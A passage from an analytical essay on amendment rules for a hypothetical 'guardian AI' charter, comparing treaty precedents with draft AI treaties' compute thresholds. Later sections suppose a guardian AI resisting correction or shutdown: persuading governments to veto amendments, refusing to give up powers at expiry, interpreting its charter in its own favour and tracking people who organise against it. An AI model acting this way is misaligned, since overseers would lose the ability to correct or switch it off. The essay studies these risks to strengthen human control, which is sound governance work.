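| Extension of the NPT, 1995 | None | No single event | Every party |
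| Additions to the chemical schedules, 2019 | Just over 6 months | 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning | Every party |
| Health amendments, 2024 | About 15 months | More than 5½ years after the pandemic began | Every party that did not reject them (182 of 196 at first) |
| Model Additional Protocol, 1997 | 7 months for the first state, more than 29 years and counting for others | More than 6 years after the discoveries in Iraq, for the first state | Each state that brings its own protocol into force (137 of 188 at the end of 2024) |

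The parties to the NPT have never adopted an amendment to it. The final documents of its review conferences take effect as political commitments on the day they are adopted, but they are not legally binding.

The fastest changes, the 1995 extension and the chemical listings, also bound the most states. Both needed only a decision of the parties, with no further action by any government. But they were also the narrowest changes, since one settled how long an existing treaty would last and the other added entries to a list. The Additional Protocol gave foreign inspectors new rights inside a country, which states would accept only individually.

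As with the Kigali Amendment, most of the wait for the health amendments came before adoption, because governments did not reach agreement until more than four years after the pandemic began. The chemical listings moved faster, partly because the question was small and technical and partly because the Convention set fixed deadlines for the Director-General and the Council.

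## Revision clauses in draft AI treaties, 2023 to 2026

Researchers and campaigners have published draft treaties on advanced AI since 2023. These drafts would not create a guardian AI. Most would restrict the training of powerful models until people know how to build them safely, and their drafters expect the restrictions to go out of date quickly. The drafts therefore come closest to worked examples of amendment rules for a global AI authority. As with older treaties, the main questions are who may propose a change, who must agree to it, who must ratify it and whom it binds.

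Most of the drafts rely on a training-compute threshold, a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a simple piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Above the threshold, a developer needs permission or may not train the model at all.

### A cap with no amendment clause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft treaty under which states would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those trained with between 10^21 and 10^24. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review these thresholds, which Article III calls "imperfect proxies that will be updated over time".

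The parties may review the thresholds and discuss changes at that meeting, but the draft does not let the meeting update them. Article VI gives that power to an international agency that does not yet exist, and the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's similar promise on disarmament is still unfulfilled after 56 years.

The draft has no voting rule for the yearly meeting or the agency, and no amendment clause. The default rules of the Vienna Convention would therefore govern any change to the text. A state that declined to ratify a stricter cap would stay bound only by the old one.

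This would hardly matter at first, because the treaty would come into force 60 days after the second ratification, and two governments can usually agree on a change. Agreement would become harder with each new party. A dissatisfied state could leave on six months' notice if it cited extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The missing amendment clause would cause the most trouble if the agency succeeded. The agency is supposed to learn how to control very powerful AI, and it may lift the 10^24 threshold once it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely. But Article II also bans human-level AI, however little computing power it takes. Lifting the threshold would leave that ban in place, and only an amendment could remove it.

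Miotti drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both have amendment clauses. He presented his text as a template for governments, which would probably add an amendment clause of their own. They would then have to choose between the two treaties' very different rules without guidance from the template.

### Who should move the number

Drafters agree that a compute threshold needs regular revision but disagree about where it should start. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found starting thresholds for regulation that differ by a factor of 10,000: 10^21 FLOP in Miotti's treaty, 10^23 in one by Tolga Bilge, 10^24 in a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 in one by the campaign group PauseAI.

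Under Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023), only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop them above 2.5 × 10^25. Raising the lower limit would let companies and national projects develop some of the models otherwise reserved for the laboratory, while raising the upper limit would let the laboratory build more powerful systems. The laboratory would therefore have an interest in both decisions, which is a reason not to rely on its advice alone.

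Views also differ on how often to revise. Miotti proposed a yearly review, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, argued for revising as often as "every couple of months". Even the Montreal Protocol's adjustments take at least a year from proposal to legal force. A treaty that followed Heim and Koessler's advice would have to let officials change the number, because a meeting of all the parties would be too slow.

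Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues defined their risk thresholds in words rather than numbers. They would send models above a "tolerable" level of risk to an international laboratory and prohibit those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist. These terms do not go out of date as a number does, but somebody must decide which models they cover, and whoever decides can change the rule's effect without a formal amendment.

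Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional treaty under which development above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the developer's models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The network could respond to new evidence without waiting for states to amend the treaty.

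Its decisions would be only as reliable as its tests, which the review describes as weak. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. According to the researcher Luca Righetti, a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

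When the tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments must show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that it is safe. This choice matters as much as how an amendment procedure treats silence, because it determines what happens when nobody can make a convincing case.

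### From fifteen seats to two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed the Sysop, now argues for halting work on superintelligence. Two versions of its draft treaty appeared within a few months of each other in 2025, and their rules for revision are almost opposite.

The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was online by September on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters warned that they were not well versed in international law. They modelled much of the draft on the UN and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a conference of all parties and a 15-member Executive Council.

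*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) replaced that Council with one made up of the United States and China. Both versions ban training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
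| Most Council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Surprise inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
| Who may propose an amendment | Any party, but a third must support considering it | The Council; other parties may only recommend one |
| Who must agree to it | Every party, or no rejection within 90 days if the Council recommends it | The United States and China |
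| Who pays the regular budget | All parties | Council members |

Under the earlier draft, an amendment could pass if no party objected, as technical changes can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Convention sends a disputed technical change to a vote, whereas under the draft a single rejection would defeat the amendment. If each of 190 parties independently had a 1% chance of rejecting an amendment, it would pass only about 15% of the time (0.99^190).

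Changing a threshold would have been much easier. If the Council did not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members voting would decide. Ten members made a quorum, so as few as six states could have set the limit for everyone, and no permanent member had a veto. The United States and China seem very unlikely to accept that for an industry both regard as vital.

Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement on AI can work without the two countries that lead the field, and the agreement will be more flexible if fewer parties are needed to modify it. The Council could later admit other powerful states, each with its own veto, but adding a member changes the governance structure and so would need the consent of both founders.

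### Three ways to change the November draft

Article XIV covers amendments to the main text. The Council sends each proposed amendment to all parties, explaining the reasons for it and its expected effects. The amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree, and no state has to ratify it. Other parties may send suggestions, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The article sets no minimum time between circulating a proposal and agreeing to it, so the other parties might have little chance to comment.

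A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, may change thresholds, definitions and inspection methods without an amendment, but either Council member can veto its actions. The definitions matter as much as the numbers, because the body can tighten or loosen the cap by redefining the unit, without changing the figure of 10^24. Miotti's treaty counts 32-bit operations, while this one counts either all operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total.

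The draft is unclear about how to revise the boundaries of restricted research, the work on algorithms and chips that it would ban or monitor. Article VIII lets the Technical Body change those boundaries, but Article XIV omits Article VIII from its examples of what the Body may change. The division responsible for research has a representative from every party, which gives states outside the Council their only regular role in revision. The draft does not explain how those representatives would make decisions, and the two Council members could veto the result.

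The Director-General may also make urgent changes to the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes take effect immediately and lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

Suppose a new training method cuts the computing power needed for a dangerous model to a tenth. The Director-General could lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day, but it would go back to 10^24 unless both Council members approved the change within 30 days. The draft does not address whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again.

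An ordinary change by the Technical Body appears to stand unless a Council member vetoes it, and the draft sets no deadline for the veto. An urgent change, however, lapses unless both members approve it. A cautious official might therefore do better to use the ordinary procedure even in an emergency, if it is fast enough.

The urgent power also requires a Director-General to use it. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years by consensus, and Article III names no deputy. If the United States and China could not agree on a successor, it would be unclear whether anyone could make an urgent change. The consensus rule does protect a serving Director-General, because a single member could veto the Director-General's decisions but could not dismiss them alone.

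During a deadlock, either country could reduce the danger by blocking individual training runs. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If one country thought a threshold of 10^24 FLOP had become unsafe, its inspectors could refuse runs between 10^22 and 10^24 without a change to the rule.

Smaller runs would escape this check. A group of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with that much compute harmless under current methods but acknowledge that research could change this. Permanently lowering the limit on small runs would require both governments to consent, or at least not to object.

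The Technical Body may test the models that developers train within the limits, to help it judge whether the thresholds need revising. These tests resemble the scientific assessments under the Montreal Protocol, except that the draft sets no timetable for them. The Council must also call a review conference of all the parties every three years. Scher and colleagues chose three years rather than the five usual in arms control because AI changes quickly, and thought the interval might have to be shorter still. The conference cannot adopt amendments or thresholds.

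### The defence of a high bar

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule mainly as protection against weakening the agreement. Companies and governments would press constantly for looser limits, but any change would need the consent of two rivals who watch each other closely. They also worry that overzealous officials would impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

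The rule fits these worries fairly well. If American companies persuaded Washington to raise the cap, Beijing could refuse. But the rule also makes the agreement as hard to tighten as to loosen. Because a fixed compute cap grows weaker as algorithms improve, this favours the side that wants looser limits.

The paper cites four treaties as precedents. States have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they have adapted through review conferences, or the Outer Space Treaty, which they have supplemented with new agreements. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention adopt non-binding confidence-building measures at conferences held every five years. The Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from technical changes, as this draft does.

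These examples show that a treaty can last for decades with its main text unchanged. They do not support the most unusual part of the proposal, which lets two parties rewrite the text for all the others. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty or the Biological Weapons Convention binds only the states that accept it, and a single opposing vote defeats an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

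The authors' commentary makes the rule sound more familiar than it is. It compares the Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the IAEA's Board, which cannot amend the Agency's Statute. It also describes amendments as needing "substantial support from the parties". That was true of the earlier version, but in this one an amendment could take effect even if every party outside the Council opposed it.

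The paper argues that an earlier treaty shows that governments can put a mechanism into practice, but not that the mechanism will work for AI. By that standard, precedent has not shown even that governments can put into practice an amendment rule controlled by two states.

### Bound without a vote

The main objection to the November draft is that other parties would have to obey amendments they cannot vote on. France, India or Brazil might join when the agreement allows them to keep certain chips in monitored facilities. The United States and China could later amend it to require that those chips be moved abroad, while exempting their own. Article XIV does not require amendments to treat Council members and other states alike.

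The UN Charter's permanent members can block amendments that would reduce their privileges, but they need other states' agreement to expand them. Under the November draft, the two Council members could protect and expand their privileges without anyone else's agreement.

Withdrawing would do little to help a party avoid an amendment. A party may leave only if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice. An amendment can take effect as soon as the Council agrees, so a state that gave notice the same day would still have to comply for a year. During that year it must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

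Even after leaving, the state would remain subject to "Protective Actions". Article XII allows parties to use sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against anyone who appears to be building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and they argue that a repeat with superintelligence would be too dangerous to allow. They admit that their conditions for withdrawal go beyond the precedents they found. If they are right about the danger, the argument for making exit so hard is strong, but a say in later changes matters more to states that cannot leave.

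By joining, these states would arguably consent in advance to changes anywhere in the text, including the rules on inspections, enforcement and withdrawal. Parties to the Montreal Protocol also consent in advance to its adjustments, but they take part in each decision, and adjustments have a narrow scope.

The better reply is that most countries have no say over advanced AI now, because companies in the United States and China decide what to build, even though the results affect everyone. An agreement that prevented a catastrophe could be worth joining even on unequal terms, and members would keep access to AI chips that outsiders would lose. The Council members would also pay the whole regular budget. Many small states might accept these terms, but they would appeal less to a government with a serious AI industry or nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that such countries will join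 only if it suits their interests.

Legislatures in the two leading countries could also object. An amendment takes effect by agreement between members of the Council, so an American president's representative might change a treaty the Senate had approved without asking the Senate again. In the methyl bromide case, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit took care to avoid that kind of question. Congress could demand a right to approve amendments, which would restore the ratification stage that the draft omits.

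Mistakes are also more likely when two states decide than when fifteen do. The table again uses the rough assumption that each state independently judges a proposal correctly four times in five.

| Rule | Chance that a needed change passes | Chance that a harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 members | 64% | 4% |
| All of 5 members | 33% | 0.03% |
| 8 of 15 members | 99.6% | 0.4% |

On these figures, a majority of 15 passes more needed changes and stops more harmful ones than two-member consensus does. Consensus among five lets through the fewest harmful changes but fails to pass two in three needed ones, so expanding the Council while keeping the veto would make deadlock more common. The case for a Council of two therefore rests on getting the United States and China to join and on nobody being able to overrule them afterwards, though its decisions would probably be worse.

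### A threshold that officials can change

The European Union already has a compute threshold with a working procedure for revision. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, which gives the developer extra duties. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the number by a "delegated act", a legal measure that the Commission adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators. Scholefield and colleagues name the EU's AI Office as the body responsible for revising the threshold, but the legal power belongs to the Commission, of which the Office is a part.

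After adopting a change, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the 27 member states vote. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law throughout the Union. National parliaments do not have to ratify it.

A change by the Commission takes effect unless a majority of all the members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council blocks it. A qualified majority is a large group of states with most of the EU's population, so no government can block a change alone. Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention also pass if no state objects, but there a single objection can affect the timetable, which it cannot do in the EU.

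The Commission's power to move the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. Under the EU's treaties, a delegated act may change only the non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could not use one to turn the Act's duties into a ban on training.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order also let an official, the Secretary of Commerce, revise its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California bill with the same threshold would have let a state agency revise it, but the governor vetoed the bill.

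The EU's procedure is quick by the standards of treaties but slower than Heim and Koessler's "couple of months", since the waiting period alone lasts three to six months unless both institutions say early that they will not object. Crossing the EU's threshold also has milder consequences than crossing a threshold in the draft treaties. The company must assess and reduce risks, and it may argue that the presumption is wrong in its model's case, whereas the November draft forbids crossing 10^24 FLOP.

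The member states could accept such a procedure partly because they had already agreed to share lawmaking, with an elected parliament to oversee the Commission and a court to settle disputes. A global AI authority would start with none of this. The EU is therefore good evidence that legislators will give officials control over a technical number if they can take it back, but weaker evidence that rival powers would do the same.

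### What governments have agreed

Governments have opened one binding treaty on AI for signature, the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened in Vilnius in September 2024 and requires states to make the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no compute threshold. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it, and Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations* called it the first legally binding agreement of its kind.

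Article 28 of the Council of Europe's AI convention brings an amendment into force only after every party has accepted it, so any party can block a change by doing nothing. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) explains that states outside the organisation that took no part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent. The Convention's broad principles should need less frequent revision than a compute threshold, but its amendment rule would suit a threshold badly.

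Governments have agreed to little on superintelligence beyond talking. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The announcement sets no limits on training that could be revised, and the two governments can change the dialogue's agenda or stop meeting whenever they like. They are the same two that would sit on the Council in the November draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished that proposal in July under the same title, still conceding in the abstract that the political will for it did not exist.

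The White House accord that followed on 29 September is an agreement between President Trump and six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. No other government is a party. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A formal amendment procedure would add little, because the signatories can agree on new wording at any time and a company that dislikes the existing wording can stop following it.

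## Which features a guardian AI charter could borrow

A cap on training compute is a good test of these amendment rules, because researchers have tried to measure how fast such a cap goes out of date. Suppose a charter bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in several of the draft treaties, and a guardian AI enforces the ban. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable models every year.

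### How far a fixed cap loosens

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast algorithms improved, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, so training became nearly three times as efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a roughly sixfold gain each year, based on models' estimated capabilities, training compute and release dates.

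| Time the change takes | Precedent | Loosening at 3 times a year | Loosening at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The least a Montreal Protocol adjustment takes from proposal to legal force | 3 times | 6 times |
| 20 months | The UN Charter amendments of 1963 | About 6 times | About 20 times |
| 5 years | The IAEA amendment of 1984, which took slightly longer | About 240 times | About 7,800 times |

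A 20-fold loosening would let developers lawfully train a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the parties set the cap. The UN and IAEA periods also start at adoption, so they leave out the years of negotiation before it.

To keep the cap as strict as it was at first, the parties would have to lower it after five years to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP at the slower rate, or about 10^20 at the faster one. Both figures are below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which the draft treaty of November 2025 requires no monitoring. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 after about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one.

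These rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from a halving every 5 months (a factor of 5.3 a year) to one every 14 months (a factor of 1.8). A second method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a factor of about 9 a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. Even at a factor of 1.8 a year, the cap would be about 20 times looser after five years.

A yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the computing power a developer uses. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers' computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so some of the apparently steady progress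 may have come from scale. A cap would limit scale and might therefore slow the gains that undermine the cap.

But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the slower rate. A twelve-month procedure could not respond to such a jump in time, and a five-year procedure could not keep up even with slow, steady progress.

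### A veto for named powers

*(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book on treaty design by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, argues that powerful states demand special procedural rights before they contribute resources to a joint effort. A veto over amendments would therefore help persuade the United States and China to join a guardian AI's charter. It would also assure each country that the other members could not amend the charter to turn the guardian against it.

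In return, everyone else accepts that one government can block a correction they all think necessary. A guardian AI might encourage that government to refuse. If the system treats its present goals as correct, like the AI with three goals in Yudkowsky's example, it has a motive to do so. Suppose it has a 10% chance of persuading any given government. With five veto holders, the probability that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If blocking an amendment took 65 refusals among 193 states, the system could expect to persuade only about 19.

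It is therefore safer to let the named powers veto amendments that expand the guardian's power than to let them veto amendments that restrict the guardian, correct it or switch it off. They might not accept that distinction, because a country that had given up weapons, relying on the guardian's protection, would care most about a veto over switching it off.

The list of named powers will also go out of date, as the UN Charter's has. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes how coffee producers dealt with a similar problem. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporter a quota, which also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers expected to grow. The parties gave the agreement a limited term and changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over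 these changes.

Vetoes in a guardian AI's charter could expire in the same way, so that their holders would have to negotiate to renew them. But a quota can shrink by a few points at a time, while a state either has a veto or doesn't, so a state would resist losing its veto much harder than Brazil resisted a smaller share of the coffee trade.

### A review with a fixed date and a default

Many treaties have an end date. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* uses a random sample of 234 agreements made between 1925 and 2004 on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most had a limited term, including over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones.

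She explains this by uncertainty. A government may doubt that it can keep a promise for ever but be confident of keeping it for ten years, so the shorter promise is more credible. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she found that states use limited terms more often when the future is harder to predict and when they are more averse to risk. The future of advanced AI is especially hard to predict. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) also reports that agreements without a limited term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one.

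This research explains more about when states choose limited terms than about what those terms achieve. Also, when a trade agreement expires, its parties lose some trade, but when a guardian's mandate expires, the only protection against a catastrophe might be lost.

A fixed date for reviewing the charter would avoid a repeat of 1955, when the UN's members agreed to hold a review conference and never set a date for it. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences meet on schedule and still fail to agree, so the date matters less than what happens to the guardian's mandate when the parties can't agree. If the mandate continues by default, anyone who benefits from the present text can block changes by stalling. If it lapses by default, a single government may be able to end it by stalling, and developers would prepare to race as soon as it expired. A middle course would let the guardian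 keep a core power, such as stopping an unsafe superintelligence, while any powers added later would lapse unless renewed.

A compute cap could fall automatically by default, as the original Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs did. Suppose the cap falls to a third of its level each year unless the parties decide otherwise. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, the cap effectively loosens twofold a year and is 32 times too loose after five years, compared with about 7,800 times for a fixed cap. If efficiency grows 1.8 times a year, the cap is about 13 times too strict after five years. That would hold back harmless work, but the parties could vote to correct it, and the affected companies would have a strong incentive to ask for a vote.

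An expiry date for a guardian AI works only if the AI gives up its powers on that date without waiting for an order or judging whether doing so is wise. Goertzel's AI Nanny would hand over control after 200 years, but a system with the goal of protecting people would have a reason to avoid handing it over. The builders would need to solve that problem before relying on the date.

### A ratification target that stays still

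The number of ratifications needed to amend the IAEA Statute rises as more states join. A guardian AI charter could instead fix the number on the day the parties adopt an amendment, so that new members could not delay the change merely by joining.

The benefit would probably be modest. If the IAEA's target had stayed at its 2019 level of 114, the amendment would now be 44 acceptances short instead of 51. If the aim is to overcome governments' inaction, it would be better for a charter to count silence as acceptance after a deadline, as the International Health Regulations do.

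A fixed number of required ratifications can also become too low. Suppose 60 states found a charter that requires 40 ratifications for any amendment. If membership grows to 180, fewer than a quarter of the members could change the mandate for all. The Montreal Protocol can keep its requirement at twenty because its amendments bind only the states that ratify them, but a single guardian AI needs one mandate that applies to every member. Its charter should therefore require the number to be recalculated from current membership for each new amendment, and frozen only while states are ratifying it.

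A frozen number also helps when a machine has to recognise that an amendment is in force. If the number depends on the current membership, somebody must decide who counts as a member, and this can be contentious. The UN argued for more than twenty years over which government represented China. A guardian that preferred its old mandate could use such a dispute as a reason to ignore the new one. The charter would therefore need a list of members fixed in advance and a human depositary whose notice the system has to accept.

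### A fast track for numbers

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) argues that a rigid constitution may suit a society whose technology changes slowly but perform poorly where change is rapid. In a guardian AI's charter, the purpose of preventing catastrophes might stand for a century, while the compute cap could need revision every year. A single amendment procedure for both would make the purpose too easy to change or the cap too hard to change.

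The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are the best precedent for separating changes to a charter's numbers from changes to its purposes. But a large enough change to a number can change a purpose too. Raising the compute cap to 10^40 FLOP would in effect repeal the ban. Lowering it to 10^18 FLOP, which a home computer could reach within days, would extend a rule meant for AI companies to households.

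A charter could therefore limit the size of fast changes. For example, an expert body might be allowed to lower the cap by up to a factor of ten in a year, while larger cuts and all increases would need a full amendment. A tenfold cut would be enough to offset gains of three or six times a year, or another jump like the transformer, but not the highest estimate of 40 times.

Even a good fast track for adjusting limits eventually stops being enough. Scher and colleagues note that the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring must shrink as training becomes more efficient. To stay equally strict, their limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall below a single chip after about two and a half years if efficiency improves at the slower rate, and after about a year and a half at the faster one. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible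 and think it would be wrong even if it were, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. That restriction would be a new kind of duty, which should not be introduced through a procedure for adjusting numbers.

The parties would also need to keep control of the definitions. If the guardian could decide how to count operations, or when several short training runs count as one long run, it could change the cap without a vote.

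### A trigger in independent scientific assessment

Governments that profit from a loose cap have little reason to point out that it is out of date. The Montreal Protocol deals with this by requiring expert assessments at least every four years. A guardian's charter would need them much more often, since in four years a fixed cap would loosen by a factor of 81 at the slower rate and about 1,300 at the faster one. The charter could also tie action more closely to evidence by requiring the parties to vote within a set time of each assessment.

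The assessment should probably force a vote rather than change the number automatically, because experts on AI disagree far more than the ozone panels did. The ozone parties changed methyl bromide's rating only slightly in 1995, whereas estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year range from less than 2 times to 40 times. If the assessors' figure took effect without a vote, companies and governments would focus on influencing the assessors.

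A shared assessment can also weaken voting as a safeguard. If the nine states in the earlier example all follow one report that is right four times in five, they are wrong 20% of the time under any voting rule. If each state judged independently with the same accuracy, a simple majority would be wrong 2% of the time. Two or three separate panels would reduce this risk, but only if they did not all use the same data and tools.

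Human assessors might well rely on a guardian AI's data, its analysis or its summary of their own findings, because the guardian would probably know more about dangerous AI than anybody else. If they did, they would be asking the system whether its own powers should grow or shrink. Scher and colleagues raise a similar doubt about plans to have AI do research on AI safety. They argue that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problems, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy.

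Other AI systems could help to check the guardian, but they might share its faults if developers trained them in similar ways. The assessors need some evidence that does not depend on any AI. Scientists can measure ozone-depleting gases in the air without relying on governments' reports. For AI development, inspectors could count chips, measure data centres' electricity use and interview staff. This evidence would be better at revealing a secret training run than a subtle flaw in the guardian's goals, and nobody has an equally independent way to look for such a flaw.

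### A right to leave

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A state that knows it can leave is more willing to join and to accept demanding obligations. But if leaving is too easy, states leave whenever the obligations become inconvenient, and the others have less reason to invest in cooperation. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to join or may simply break the rules.

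In one random sample of 142 treaties, most of them between two states, 60% had an exit clause. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but they affected only 191 of the 5,416 treaties, or 3.5%. An exit clause therefore does not normally lead most parties to leave. One reason may be that withdrawing damages a state's reputation. The political scientist Averell Schmidt found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it.

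These findings apply poorly to a guardian AI. When a country leaves a trade agreement, it gives up the benefits and escapes the duties. A country that left a guardian's charter would still be in danger from a superintelligence built elsewhere, and other countries from one built there. If the guardian kept acting inside the country, the country would lose only its vote by leaving, much as Pasvolsky warned about the UN in 1945. If the guardian stopped acting there, developers could move there.

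Members can also apply pressure by threatening to leave. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, withdrawing its funding, and rejoined after pressing both to change. This can work because international organisations depend on their members for funds, but a guardian that controlled its own power supply and computers might not depend on its members for what it needs to run.

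The parties could replace the individual right to leave with a collective one. For instance, if a third of the members gave notice within the same year, the guardian would lose all but its core power until the parties agreed on new terms. This would protect members against a mandate that many had come to oppose, but a single country that had been wronged would still have no remedy. The arrangement would also work only if humans controlled the guardian, since it could otherwise ignore notices from even 60 governments.

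### Where a machine differs from a government

Treaties have survived with few amendments partly because governments do not follow them to the letter. According to Helfer, governments interpret vague terms for themselves, withhold funds, stay away from meetings, agree on unwritten changes and let treaties fall out of use. Some scholars even treat breaches as a safety valve. UN members have adapted the Charter informally by reinterpreting its rule on abstentions and ceasing to apply its clauses on enemy states.

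National constitutions also contain outdated material. Elkins and colleagues note that Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. Obsolete rules do little harm when officials can ignore them, but a guardian AI that enforced its charter literally would apply them. If such a guardian had inherited the UN Charter, it might still apply the enemy-state clauses to Germany and Japan.

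The small number of formal treaty amendments is a poor guide to how many a guardian's charter would need, because states made many of their changes without amending the text. A guardian that enforced its charter literally would force states to make each such change by formal amendment, using procedures that have often taken years.

One remedy would be for the system to follow a rule's purpose when the wording has become absurd, which is close to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. But a guardian could also use that freedom to interpret the rules in its own favour, and the more discretion it has, the harder it is for people to prove that it has exceeded its authority.

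Human rulers often get around constitutional limits, and political scientists have a theory of it. According to Elkins and colleagues, a ruler who faces such a limit may amend it, obtain a convenient interpretation of it, or discard the constitution. Judges cannot stop this by force. Rulers hold back mainly because they fear that citizens and officials will resist together, and a written constitution helps people do so by defining a violation that everyone can recognise.

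That protection would be much weaker against a guardian AI. A government needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, while a sufficiently capable AI may need none of them. It might also detect people organising against it, because surveillance would be part of its job. Clear wording would still help people recognise a violation, but they would need some way to act on it.

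A guardian will need some emergency power to act before any meeting can authorise it. Human rights treaties also grant emergency powers, letting governments suspend some rights in a crisis. Helfer reports that stable democracies, where courts and voters can punish abuse, are among the most frequent users of these clauses and usually disclose how long the suspension will last. Governments without such checks generally do not name the rights they have suspended, and keep the measures in place for years. The evidence suggests that time limits on a guardian's emergency power work when somebody outside the guardian can enforce them.

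For these reasons, people, not the guardian, should have the final say on what the charter means, and they must be able to switch the system off without its cooperation. That ability depends on engineering, not on any amendment procedure, and nobody has shown that it is possible to switch off a superintelligence this way.

### The case for a mandate that is hard to change

The arguments so far mostly favour a flexible charter, but the case for a rigid one is also strong. A ban on dangerous training would face constant pressure to loosen it, and that pressure would need to succeed only once. If the chance of that were 5% each year, the ban would have about a 21% chance of surviving 30 years. A tougher amendment rule that cut the yearly chance to 1% would raise the chance of survival to about 74%.

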